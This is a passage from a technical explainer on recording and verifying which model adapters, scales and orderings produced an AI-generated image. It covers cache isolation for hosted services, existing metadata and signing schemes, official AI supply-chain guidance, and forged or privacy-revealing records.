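If a digest or scale does not match, the loader should stop and report which field failed. It should never substitute another file with the same name, download the newest revision or continue without the missing adapter. A different library version may be acceptable for everyday use, but a strict rebuild should also fail if the version differs, because a new version may calculate scales differently.

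The developers can test the loader with harmless files. In separate tests, they can change one byte of an adapter, double alpha in its configuration, and swap the order of two adapters in the model software but not in the record. The loader should refuse all three.

Two machines may round numbers differently, so even a correct rebuild may not produce an identical image, and a small difference does not prove that the record is false. An investigator can allow for this by first measuring how much the same model's images vary between the machines.

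### Keeping customers' adapters apart

Hosted services keep popular adapters in memory to avoid loading them for every request. If a service looks them up by the names customers choose, it may confuse two adapters with the same name. Using a short digest is also unsafe, because a customer could create two adapters with the same digest, or try to create one whose digest matches that of someone else's adapter.

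A better cache key combines the customer's internal account number with the full digests of the base model, weight file and configuration. If the service stores merged models, the key must also include the complete ordered list of adapters, their scales, the combination method and the precision. Otherwise a customer who asks for a scale of 0.5 might receive a cached model that the service merged at 1.0.

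The service should look up adapters by account number as well as digest, because knowing a digest should not give anyone access to the file. If it used the digest alone, a customer who found another's digest in an image's metadata might be able to use that adapter. Even if the service refused the request, an unusually quick response could reveal that another customer had already loaded the same file. Services can safely share cached copies of public adapters but should keep private ones separate.

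Language-model services also store intermediate results from earlier prompts to avoid recomputing them. These results depend on the adapters and scales too, so the key used to store them needs to include both.

### What existing schemes record

Image programs already save some of this information. Stable-Diffusion-WebUI saves the prompt, seed and short hashes in the image's metadata, and the prompt includes each adapter's name and multiplier. ComfyUI can embed its whole workflow, which preserves the chain of loaders and both strengths for every adapter. But it identifies adapters by file name, so someone with a different file of the same name may unknowingly produce a different image.

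Content Credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), attach a signed history to an image or other media file. For an AI-generated image, they typically record that an AI system made it and which product was used. They can also list inputs with their digests and include custom entries, so they could carry the whole sample record.

CycloneDX and SPDX are formats for bills of materials, which list the components of a piece of software. Both can describe AI models and include digests, versions and sources. According to Sigstore's documentation, its signing tool Cosign supports both formats. ralphbean explains in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that a bill of materials lists a model's components, whereas a model signature helps to verify the model's integrity and authenticity.

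| Scheme | How it identifies an adapter | Scale and order | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-Diffusion-WebUI metadata | Name and 12-digit hash | Multipliers and order in the prompt, but not alpha | No |
| ComfyUI workflow | File name | Strengths and order in the workflow, but not alpha | No |
| Content Credentials | Optional list of inputs with digests | Only in custom entries | Yes |
| CycloneDX and SPDX | Name, version, source and full digest | Only in custom or general-purpose fields | Optional |

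None of these schemes covers everything, but a service could combine them instead of inventing a new one. It could list the files in a CycloneDX or SPDX inventory, keep the scales and order in a small JSON file like the sample, and sign both together with the OpenSSF format. Other programs could read the records more easily if services used the same names for the extra fields.

### Official guidance from 2025 and 2026

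The most relevant official advice is *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published in October 2025 and NCSC New Zealand published in March 2026. Agencies from Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States also support it.

It recommends checking models with hashes and digital signatures, but warns that these detect only changes made after publication. It also advises organisations to keep a registry of the specific model versions they have tested and approved, and to ask suppliers for an AI bill of materials. Finally, it recommends reproducible builds, in which developers publish a model's components and assembly instructions so that users can build the model themselves and compare its digest.

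The sample record applies the same idea to adapters. The base model and adapters are the components, and the scales, order and combination method are the instructions. The official guidance does not mention any of those three settings. An organisation that approved each adapter separately could follow the guidance and still run an untested combination, so its registry should list approved combinations as well as files.

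The US National Security Agency and its partners had already issued advice on AI data security in May 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) describes it as ten recommendations, aimed mainly at government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The advice covers the data organisations use to train and run AI systems, so it is less directly relevant to someone downloading a finished adapter.

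### Missing, forged and revealing records

Metadata is easy to remove. A screenshot does not include the original image's metadata, and many websites delete metadata when they resize an upload. Keeping a copy of the metadata on the server helps only if the service can match the image to that copy. Resizing changes the image's digest, so the service would need an identifier that survives resizing, such as an invisible watermark containing a record number. Watermarks can also fail, and an image without a record may have come from any model.

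Records can also be false. Anyone can type another adapter's digest into an image's metadata, perhaps to blame that adapter's maker for an offensive picture. A signature would show which person or service vouched for the record, but the signer could still be lying or mistaken. The best check is to rebuild the model from the record and repeat the generation. A very close match is strong evidence that the record is accurate, because an unrelated adapter is unlikely to produce the same image from the same seed.

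A service has more control over its own records than over the metadata in customers' images. It can write each record at generation time, from the files loaded in memory, and send it to a log that the model process cannot edit. The record is then protected even if a malicious adapter or a later break-in compromises that process. These records are enough to investigate most incidents, whether or not customers keep the image metadata.

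Detailed records may reveal private adapters. Anyone with a copy of an adapter file can compare its digest with the recorded one to confirm that a customer used it, even though the digest does not contain the weights. The repository's name may reveal more, for example that a company is preparing an advertising campaign for an unannounced product. Sigstore's public log also shows the signer's identity, often an email address. Maruseac and colleagues' specification allows private Sigstore instances, which avoid this public disclosure.

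The service can keep the full record internally and publish only a random record number with the image. If outsiders need to see whether two images came from the same adapter, the service can publish a keyed digest of the adapter. Outsiders cannot test this digest against files they have, because computing it requires the service's secret key. An investigator with permission can ask the service for the original record.
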